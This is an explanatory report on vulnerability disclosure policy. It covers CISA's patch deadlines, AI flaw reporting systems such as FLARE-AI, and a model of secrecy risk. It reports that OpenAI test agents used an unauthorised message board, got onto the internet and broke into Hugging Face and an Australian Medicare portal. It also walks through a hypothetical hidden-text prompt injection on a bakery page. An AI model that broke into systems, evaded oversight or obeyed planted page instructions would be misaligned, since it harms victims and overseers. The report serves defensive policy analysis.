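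CISA uses its own version of *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* to decide how much attention a flaw needs, based on exploitation, technical impact, automation, how widely essential services depend on the product, and public well-being. The most urgent category, "Act", calls for senior managers to get involved and for repair as soon as possible.

On 10 June 2026 CISA turned some of these ideas into deadlines for federal civilian agencies. Its binding directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), uses four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, and each agency determines which of its own systems are exposed.

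CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadlines for all 16 combinations of the four criteria. A flaw that meets all four must be fixed within three days, and the agency must also do a forensic check for signs that attackers have already got in. Any flaw in the KEV catalogue must be fixed within 14 days at most. If a flaw is not in the catalogue, the system is not exposed and the attack can't be automated, the agency may wait until the system's next major upgrade, even if an attacker could gain total control.

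Under CISA's implementation guidance for the forensic check, an agency should save evidence that would disappear when a computer is switched off and then apply critical patches, all within 24 hours of the flaw entering the catalogue. Patching first may destroy evidence of an earlier break-in. The agency should produce a report within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy.

This approach depends on few flaws being urgent. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At that rate, an agency with 50,000 open vulnerabilities would still have 500 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than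 a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026.

### One flaw at a bank and a hospital

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about who should hurry. For example, a hypothetical flaw in a file-transfer program gives an attacker total control of the server, and the attack can be fully automated. Somebody has published a demonstration, but there are no known attacks.

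A bank runs the program on the internet so that customers can upload documents. An attack could shut down one of the bank's essential services but would not injure anybody, so the human impact is medium. A hospital runs the same program on a restricted internal network, where it carries medication orders to the wards. An attacker who reached it there could change doses and kill patients, so the human impact is very high. The directive binds neither organisation, but CISA encourages others to follow it.

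| | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 26-04, no known attacks | 3 days | 60 days |
| SSVC, no known attacks | Scheduled maintenance | Out-of-cycle |
| BOD 26-04, known attacks | 3 days and a forensic check | 3 days and a forensic check |
| SSVC, known attacks | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |

Before any attacks, CISA's directive ranks the bank first because its server is exposed, while SSVC ranks the hospital first because people could die. Both rankings are defensible. The directive's criteria leave out injury, which makes it quick to apply across thousands of systems but a poor guide for a hospital. The bank could extend its deadline from three days to 60 by taking the server off the internet.

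Once attacks begin and CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, the disagreement disappears. Both methods tell both organisations to hurry.

### Can a central body rank for everyone?

Moussouris doubts that one order of patching can suit everyone. In Luta Security's article on Gold Eagle, she says that two and possibly three of the directive's four criteria are subjective and specific to each organisation.

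The bank and the hospital support her main conclusion, but she overstates the problem with the criteria. Exposure clearly differs between operators, but a flaw's KEV catalogue status is the same for everybody, and CISA can usually judge automation and technical impact from the flaw itself. Local settings may still matter, for example if an operator runs the program with so few permissions that total control of it gives an attacker little. But correcting a few of CISA's answers takes much less work than researching every flaw from scratch.

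The directive omits the most important local fact, that the hospital's file-transfer server carries medication orders. Only the hospital knows this. A central body can publish the facts about a flaw that are true everywhere, but the operator has to add what depends on the affected system. Similarly, *What is SSVC?* describes SSVC, CERT/CC's own method, as "not a one-size-fits-all system" and encourages users to choose their own questions and timescales.

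The objection also assumes that operators have somebody to do this. A rural hospital without security staff may do better with CISA's default deadlines than with no ranking. The most useful central service there might be a default order with one or two exceptions, such as moving anything connected to patient care to the top. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, and the agency recommends automating it wherever possible, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Automation makes sense for the three answers CISA publishes, but a computer can't look up the human impact if nobody has recorded what each server is for.

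Agreement on a flaw's priority is easiest when attackers are already exploiting it. A central body therefore does more good by spotting attacks early and telling everyone than by refining the ranking of thousands of flaws that nobody has exploited.

### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Three private efforts to handle the flood of reports started in the weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. Moussouris distinguishes them by task. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, coordinates disclosure through Akrites. Chainguard organises findings through Athena. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell.

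Akrites, Athena and Lightwell each overlap with government work at a different point. Like CERT/CC, Akrites brings the people who find a flaw together with the software's maintainers before the flaw becomes public. Athena is closest to Gold Eagle's software for sorting incoming reports. Lightwell overlaps with Gold Eagle's mission to get patches written and distributed, the part of that mission the government has explained least. Lightwell sells its fixes, so users who don't buy them benefit only if the fixes also reach the free version of the software.

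Competition could be useful, since nobody yet knows the best way to handle reports on this scale. A maintainer who distrusts the US government could work with Akrites, and a bank might pay IBM for a tested patch. But a finder now has more places to send the same report. If one company reports a flaw to Akrites and another reports it to Gold Eagle, neither body can spot the duplicate unless they compare unpublished flaws, which both have good reason to keep secret. States are also adding their own programmes. California announced one in August to help find vulnerabilities in state systems and critical infrastructure.

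Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes that the private projects will cooperate with one another and with Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that there would be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every vulnerability. That would be sensible, but somebody has to design the process and persuade finders to follow it. In August, it was still unclear how the government's system would fit with the private ones.

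The same problem limits deconfliction, because Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning only among its own participants. If ten teams plan to scan a popular library and four of them take part, perfect coordination reduces those four scans to one, leaving seven in total. The other six teams may be abroad, work for criminals, or prefer to choose their own targets.

Preventing those three scans could even do some harm. A second model may find flaws that the first one missed. When two teams find the same flaw independently, maintainers learn that it is fairly easy to find, which is a good reason to fix it sooner. Duplicate scanning wastes money on computing, but much of the burden on maintainers comes from duplicate reports, which a coordinator can merge without telling anyone what to scan.

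### The capacity of CERT/CC and the vulnerability database

CERT/CC has always had to turn some reports away. An analyst who receives one can decline it, follow it without taking action, or coordinate it. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* lists seven considerations:

- whether the report is already public
- whether the finder has tried to contact the software's maker
- whether the report is credible
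- how many makers need to fix the flaw
- whether they are responding
- how useful the flaw would be to an attacker
- whether it threatens public safety

CERT/CC normally declines a case if the flaw is already public or the finder has not contacted any maker. It makes an exception when a flaw affects several makers, threatens public safety and would let attackers automatically reach especially valuable targets. Analysts are also less likely to take a case if the maker is already responding.

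These rules spare a small staff work that others can do, but they exclude many of the reports that AI produces. A flaw in one open-source project with an active maintainer is a weak candidate for coordination, even if it is real. If a company found 400 such flaws, CERT/CC would probably tell the company to report most of them itself. The centre is more useful for the few flaws that affect many products.

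Even that may be too much for the current staff, which Moussouris considers too small for Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Neither gave staff numbers, so it is hard to say how many more analysts the centre would need. Automation can help sort reports, but analysts still have to track down manufacturers that do not reply and settle disputes about publication dates.

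The National Vulnerability Database has a similar shortage later in the process. NIST no longer tries to analyse every record, so some lack severity scores and lists of affected products. CISA's published answers can partly replace the scores but not the lists, and without the lists an operator may not realise that a flaw affects its systems.

The rebuilt CVE system that Leiserson and colleagues want would also have to handle flaws that never get a CVE number. By November, the flaws Anthropic had found had received 629 patches but only 230 CVE records. They had also received 503 GitHub Security Advisories, though one flaw can have both an advisory and a CVE record. Some maintainers release fixes without any advisory. CISA's answers cover only flaws with a CVE number, so an operator following the federal method may put off an update without knowing that it fixes a serious flaw.

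More analysts at CERT/CC and NIST would help people choose which flaws to repair, but they would not write the patches. Moussouris therefore wants governments to pay the open-source maintainers who write them. She also suggests requiring companies that sell closed software to spend a share of their profits on the open-source libraries they use, and holding commercial vendors legally liable for insecure products. Liability might make a large company fix its own code faster, but it would do little for an unpaid volunteer unless the money reached the project. In the earlier calculation, maintainers would have to repair 60% more flaws each week to keep the backlog from growing.

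## How are flaws and incidents in AI systems themselves reported?

There is no settled way for someone who finds a flaw in an AI system to report it to the people who can fix it. Coordinated disclosure works best when a product has a known version, a maintainer and a patch, and an AI flaw may have none of these. It can be just as unclear where to report incidents, in which an AI system has already done something harmful or forbidden. When AI agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, their developer reported it in September through an inbox for tips about software vulnerabilities.

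### A hidden instruction and a lemon cake

Suppose a bakery's web page contains white text on a white background that instructs AI assistants to recommend the lemon cake. People can't see the text, but an assistant reads it along with the rest of the page. When a user asks which of the bakery's loaves keeps longest, the assistant recommends the lemon cake. Nobody is hurt, but an attacker could use the same weakness to do real harm.

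The finder first asks the same question 20 times to check that the result was not a fluke, and the cake comes up three times. Many software bugs appear every time under the same conditions, but a model's output is partly random, so this flaw may not. If the true failure rate is 15%, an analyst who repeats the question five times has a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss the report. The finder should therefore give the company that makes the assistant the exact question, the number of attempts and the number of failures. The finder should also tell the bakery, since someone other than the bakery may have planted the text.

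The company then needs to know which version failed, but the finder may not know, because an assistant can keep its name while its maker changes the model behind it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes, and which people use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that a useful report includes the model, the version, how the finder reached it and the finder's location, since laws differ between places. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the assistant's maker should pass the report to that company.

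Next, the finder tries two rival assistants, and one of them also recommends the cake. When ordinary software products share a faulty component, a coordinator can look for the products that include it. Two AI models may share a weakness without sharing any code, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, so testing is the only way to find out which are affected. The affected rival's developer needs a report, and so does a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can contact companies the finder has never heard of. The proposed AI-ISAC or the SAFE exchange could also receive the report if they open.

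Fixing a flaw may involve several companies. The assistant's maker can strip invisible text from web pages before the model reads them. This is quick, but it protects only one product and doesn't stop instructions in visible text. The model's developer can retrain the model to ignore instructions in web pages. That would help every product built on the model, but it would take longer and might change how the model behaves elsewhere. Companies that run their own copies of the model need to know about the new version, because the developer can't replace those copies.

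It is also hard to tell when the repair is complete. If a filter cuts the failure rate from 15% to 1%, a new test of 20 questions has an 82% chance of showing no failures. A service that answers a million such questions a day would still get about 10,000 of them wrong. The developer should tell the finder how much rarer the failure has become, because the word "fixed" doesn't show how often it still occurs.

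Most of these differences are of degree, since some software bugs are also intermittent or hard to trace. A larger gap is that software disclosure was never meant for flaws that involve no attacker, such as a model that treats some job applicants unfairly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models needed their own disclosure process because people were reporting such harms in a largely ad hoc way.

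### Developers' own programmes and bug bounties

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system usually reports it to the developer first. The large AI companies run reporting programmes, and some pay for useful reports through bug bounties. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, government agencies, security organisations and incident databases. The table shows six of them and FLARE-AI, the group's own system.

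| Where the report goes | Systems covered | Problems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
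| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | All of these, and hazards | 6 | 17–30 |

The developers' forms are short, which makes reporting easier but gives the recipient less information. They also cover only what the company chooses to include. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of attack through prompts and accepts three of them in its programme. A finder with the lemon-cake flaw would have to read each company's rules to learn whether it qualifies. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous.

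A bounty can reward the finder and bring the report to people who know the model, but it does much less for others whose systems have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, but a finder cannot know whether a particular report will be shared. The alternative is to report to every company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

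### The 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, set out a wider plan. It named three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: people were not in the habit of reporting them, few programmes accepted reports, and outside testers had no legal protection. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), by Longpre and Appel, asked developers to invest in overcoming all three. The plan grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted a standard report, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to pass reports between organisations. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Longpre said that AI companies lagged far behind cybersecurity and software development in flaw reporting.

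FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build a standard flaw report and a way to pass it on. It does not provide legal protection and can't make a developer respond. Its lead authors work at MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and Hugging Face. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute advised on the project and connected it to CERT/CC's platform, VINCE. In mid-2025 the group consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. People who find flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

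The compromise is a form that changes with the answers. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The finder of the lemon-cake flaw would probably answer no, yes and no to the three questions. The third concerns material that can be a crime merely to possess, so a yes ends the ordinary process, and the site directs the finder to the authorities instead of accepting the material. Otherwise the finder identifies the affected products and describes the problem. The form includes standard lists of flaws and harms, questions about possible attackers where relevant, and links to the developer's policies that the flaw may violate. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder with more time can fill in up to 30.

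The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can just download the file, or can send it to recipients chosen from a list of dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The site suggests recipients based on the products named in the report. By default, it does not store reports, so they cannot be stolen from it.

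When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced the file and a list of where to send it. Its creators do not appear to have published any figures on use, and they left its effect on reporting rates and the speed of analysis to future research. The trials they describe show only that security researchers identified confusing parts of early versions, which the team then changed.

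If delivery works, it will mainly save the finder time. Recipients will still have to confirm the flaw, and a single submission could set a dozen companies investigating the same report. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. A coordinator could reduce both problems by testing the flaw first and contacting only the companies it affects. CERT/CC seems well suited to this, since its rules favour cases that involve several makers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts and the institute's AI security team will review FLARE-AI reports that arrive in VINCE and arrange disclosure where they think it is warranted. CISA has since moved its own cases to VINCE-NT, so a report that reaches CERT/CC may not reach CISA.

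### CVE numbers for AI flaws

CERT/CC can also give an AI flaw a CVE number. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's AI security team, sees the numbers and accompanying notices as a way to ensure everyone who builds on an affected tool learns of the flaw. With a CVE number, federal agencies could also apply CISA's repair deadlines to a flaw in an AI product they run.

How well a numbered record suits a flaw depends on the flaw's cause. If the assistant recommends the lemon cake because its software fails to remove invisible text, the record can name the product, the faulty versions and the version that fixes them. If the cause is the model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads, it is less clear whether to create one record for the general weakness, one for each model or one for each product. A new version of a model might also bring back a failure that an older record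 lists as fixed. FLARE-AI's designers allow for this by making their reports compatible with both the CVE system, for conventional security vulnerabilities, and AVID, a database for flaws specific to AI.

A sensible rule would be to assign an identifying number to any flaw that people outside the developer have to act on. A company that runs its own copy of a model, or has built a product around one, needs a name for the flaw and a way to check whether it has the repaired version. A number is less useful when the developer can fix a hosted service for everyone overnight, though it would still leave a public record.

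### Who told Hugging Face?

All these systems rely on somebody noticing a flaw and wanting to report it. In the two best-known AI incidents of 2026, the developer whose models caused the harm had the most to report.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant the May discovery was, and they restarted the tests after repairs. By 8 July, OpenAI had told the software company JFrog that the agents had exploited a vulnerability in one of its products. OpenAI therefore reported the ordinary software flaw to JFrog within days, while OpenAI's own security leaders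 still did not understand what the agents were doing.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI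 could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said that the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Their work is good evidence about the agents, but it does not verify the dates of notification, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned response were outside their remit. Their report also appeared on 26 August, five weeks after the public admission. On the same day, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

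### Who told Australia?

The Australian breach happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

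Nobody seems to have noticed OpenAI's Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went back through billions of earlier test and training runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at an address where members of the public can report security problems. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

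The agency checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, learned of it on 15 September, and Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

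| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identified the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI had told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Total delay | About 10 days | 84 days |
| Delay after OpenAI knew | A day at most | At least 29 days |

OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, but later accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such events. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

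The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The form of the email probably made the incident even harder to recognise. It looked like a tip about a flaw, so Services Australia checked whether the flaw existed, as an agency should. But the more important news was that a company's AI agent had already used the flaw.

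The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, including for AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans to set up an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported.

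### What can two cases say about voluntary notification?

For about 55 days of the 84-day delay in the Australian case, OpenAI had apparently not realised that the breach had happened. Better monitoring of the agents might have shortened that period, but better reporting channels would not have. Even in the Hugging Face case, somebody inside OpenAI had seen a warning sign in May, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

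OpenAI knew enough by 12 August to warn Services Australia about the vulnerability in its portal, but chose to wait another 29 days until it had a complete account. Because reporting was voluntary, the company was free to make that choice. Its caution is understandable if it feared making a false statement, but the agency bore the risk of the delay and could have started repairs while the investigation continued.

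OpenAI moved much faster with Hugging Face, for several possible reasons. Its staff had caught the agents while they were still active. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so silence would have been hard to defend. The two companies also work in the same industry and may have known whom to call. Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations, which lead to different remedies.

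Governments could publish a named contact for AI developers without passing a law, which would be easy and would help in any case. If OpenAI had telephoned the National Cyber Security Coordinator on 10 September, senior officials could have known that day instead of nine days later. Developers could also agree to state in the first line of a report whether they are reporting a flaw or a break-in.

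The two cases can't show how often developers give prompt notice, because a late warning to a government becomes a scandal while a quiet same-day warning to a victim may never make the news. Both cases also involve OpenAI, whose review after the first uncovered the second. Since both were break-ins at outside organisations, they provide little evidence about whether developers pass on ordinary flaws such as the lemon cake.

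In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also engaged with US government websites, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). PM&C mentions comparable incidents that Anthropic revealed. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every incident and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. If the logs recorded when each company discovered an incident and when it told the victim, outsiders with access could work out whether 29 days is unusual.

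## When should a vulnerability be disclosed, and to whom?

Coordinated disclosure works if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw before there is a patch. As AI makes attackers more likely to do so, the original finder gains less from telling only a few people.

### What does each choice cost?

Suppose a security company's AI model finds a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a popular home router. If the company stays silent, it gives attackers no help, but the router's owners stay exposed, and the next person to find the flaw may be a criminal.

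The company could tell only the router's maker. The maker has the code and can write the patch, and few people could leak the secret. But the maker may put the work off, because its customers don't know about the flaw and so can't complain. Internet providers, who might be able to block the attack on their networks, don't know about the flaw either.

A small trusted group might include those providers, the supplier of the faulty component and two rival makers that also use it. They could prepare their defences at the same time, but each has employees, contractors and email accounts through which details of the flaw could leak.

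A government may know from its intelligence work whether a hostile state is already using the flaw, and it can get its own agencies to act. But its spies may want to use the flaw themselves.

Finally, the company could publish everything. Careful owners would switch off remote access that evening, but most owners would never see the announcement, while criminals would see it and learn how to attack. As a compromise, the company could tell owners to switch off remote access until a patch arrives, without explaining why. This gives owners a defence without revealing the method, although it still hints at where to look.

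The law professor Peter Swire argued in 2004 that secrecy works best against an attacker who gets one try. A hidden pit surprises the first soldier who crosses a field, but software attackers can try repeatedly with little effort and learn from each failure. AI further reduces the effort each attempt takes, so Swire's argument against relying on secrecy is stronger now than when he made it.

### Deadlines

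Finders who report to a maker often set a deadline, so that the maker can't delay indefinitely. The best known is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives makers. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before it explains the flaw, so that people can install the update. If not, it publishes when the 90 days end. If attackers are already using the flaw, makers get only seven days. CERT/CC's usual period is 45 days.

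Organisations have recently changed their disclosure policies in different ways. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires, without giving technical details. Google wanted to alert companies that build on the product and would have to pass on the patch. The trial also covers flaws found by Google's AI agent Big Sleep. That year OpenAI set no default disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software, partly because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. The curl team has since stopped keeping low- and medium-severity flaws secret because it had too many reports to handle.

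A fixed deadline suits a maker that receives a few reports and has the staff to deal with them. It works badly when a finder sends a large batch to volunteers. If a project receives valid reports of 60 flaws on one day and can repair three a week, it will need 20 weeks to repair them all. With a 90-day deadline, it will have repaired only 38 in time, and a finder who keeps strictly to the deadline will publish the other 22 without patches. The finder could instead send the reports in smaller batches, but then the volunteers might not learn of the most dangerous flaw until the last batch.

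When a finder has 60 flaws to report to two volunteers, it would be better to send a short list of all 60 at once, agree on an order, and start a separate disclosure period for each flaw when its turn comes. A strict deadline wouldn't give the volunteers more time to work on fixes. The finder should keep one for a large company, though, because it can make a reluctant company work faster and the company can hire more people.

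### A simple model of secrecy

Telling more people can speed up a repair, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose attackers independently find a flaw at a rate of *r* per day, each of *n* recipients leaks it at a rate of *q* per day, and the repair takes *T* days. The chance that attackers learn of the flaw before the repair is ready is:

1 − exp(−(*r* + *qn*)*T*)

The sum *r* + *qn* is the total daily rate at which the secret can get out, whether through discovery or a leak. The exponential term is the chance that it stays secret for all *T* days, so one minus that term is the chance that it gets out in that time.

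In the table, the finder either tells 10 parties, who need 60 days, or 200 parties, who need 30. All the values are invented. Except in the last row, each recipient leaks at a rate of 0.0001 per day, or about once in 27 years.

| | 10 recipients, 60 days | 200 recipients, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery, *r* = 0.002 | 16% | 48% |
| Fast discovery, *r* = 0.02 | 72% | 70% |
| Slow discovery, leaks a tenth as likely | 12% | 11% |

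When attackers are slow, the small group is much safer. The 200 recipients finish in half the time, but their combined leak rate is ten times the rate at which attackers find the flaw. When attackers are fast, the larger group is slightly safer, because discovery is as likely as a leak from that group, and finishing 30 days sooner outweighs the risk from the extra recipients. The two choices are equally risky when attackers' discovery rate is 0.018 per day, or about once every 56 days.

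The last row shows why it matters whom the finder tells. If recipients are ten times more careful, the large group does as well as the small one even when attackers are slow. A coordinator who can't speed up the repair might still reduce the risk by checking how recipients store what they receive.

The formula also gives a test for adding one more party. With 10 recipients, a 60-day repair and slow discovery, adding an eleventh is worth the risk only if it shortens the repair by at least about two days. With fast discovery, seven hours is enough. A router maker's engineers could easily save that much time by hearing from the supplier of the faulty component, but telling an official who only wants to stay informed would save none.

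The model assumes that the extra people speed up the work. If 200 recipients need 50 days instead of 30, the risk with fast discovery rises to 86%, above the small group's 72%. The model also assumes that the rates stay constant, that every recipient is equally likely to leak, and that leaks happen independently and go straight to attackers. In practice, one stolen password could expose a mailing list that all 200 recipients use.

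The danger also doesn't end when the patch is ready, because operators can take weeks to install it and attackers can study it to find the flaw. The model measures only the chance that attackers learn of a flaw, not the harm they do with it. Telling only a small group may be better for a flaw that could shut down a power station, even if attackers are slightly more likely to learn of it, because the group's members can protect the station first.

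### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017, before AI could find flaws in large numbers, measured how often different people found the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and other widely used software, and found that people had independently discovered 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure was 14% within 60 days.

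RAND's estimate implies a rate of about 0.00016 per day. At that rate, the model above gives a risk of 7% with 10 recipients and 45% with 200, so keeping the group small was clearly right. The higher range from Herr and his colleagues implies a rate of 0.0004 to 0.0006 per day, and their Android figure implies about 0.0025.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any flaw that another spy agency had found and kept secret. Herr and his colleagues relied on bug records, which show when two finders report the same flaw to its maker. Those finders were mostly defenders searching popular products, and criminals might search elsewhere. Neither study directly measured the rate used in the model, which is how quickly attackers find a flaw that a defender already knows about.

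Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the period since AI models began finding flaws in bulk. There is good reason to expect a higher rate, since many people can now run the same model on the same code. But the rate of 0.02 in the table is an illustration, not a measurement.

The rate of rediscovery probably depends heavily on which model found the flaw. If a free model finds it in ten minutes, the finder should assume someone else will soon find it too. If only a restricted model like Mythos can find it, secrecy is more useful until other developers release equally capable models. Finders could test this by giving the same code to a few public models before deciding whom to tell. This would take little effort and be a better guide to a particular flaw than an average from 2017.

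A clearinghouse could measure how often separate finders discover the same flaw. Suppose one company reports 40 flaws in a library and another, working separately, reports 30, including 12 that the first also reported. The first company had found 40% of what the second found. Gold Eagle has to identify such duplicates anyway, so if it also had the date of each discovery, it could estimate how quickly they occur and publish the figure without revealing any of the flaws. The estimate would still mostly describe defenders, but it would be a much better guide to setting disclosure deadlines than anything available now.

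### Can a government keep the flaw for itself?

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work or law enforcement. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

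An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies involved, including intelligence agencies and the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. These agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the first agency's proposal. If they don't, a review board tries to reach a consensus and can settle the matter by a vote. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. When it withholds a flaw, it reviews the decision a year later.

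Faster rediscovery should therefore make the board disclose more flaws, since there is little benefit in withholding one that China will find next month. It also makes a yearly review far too slow, because at the model's fast rate, attackers would almost certainly find a withheld flaw before the board met again.

The process has had some effect. For 2023, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision. It did not publish the number withheld, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of what the agencies knew or a small part of it.

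The charter also exempts from the process flaws that agencies obtain under non-disclosure agreements, which are reportedly very common when governments buy flaws. In Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using disclosing security vulnerabilities*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation called the charter a huge step forward on transparency. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, liked parts of it but objected to this exception.

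The government doesn't appear to have said whether the process covers what companies send to Gold Eagle, and the answer probably depends on how the government learns of the flaw. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which is broad enough to include a report from a company. CISA's exemption should cover a flaw that becomes one of CISA's own disclosure cases, but the review board could decide to withhold a flaw that the government finds with its own scanning.

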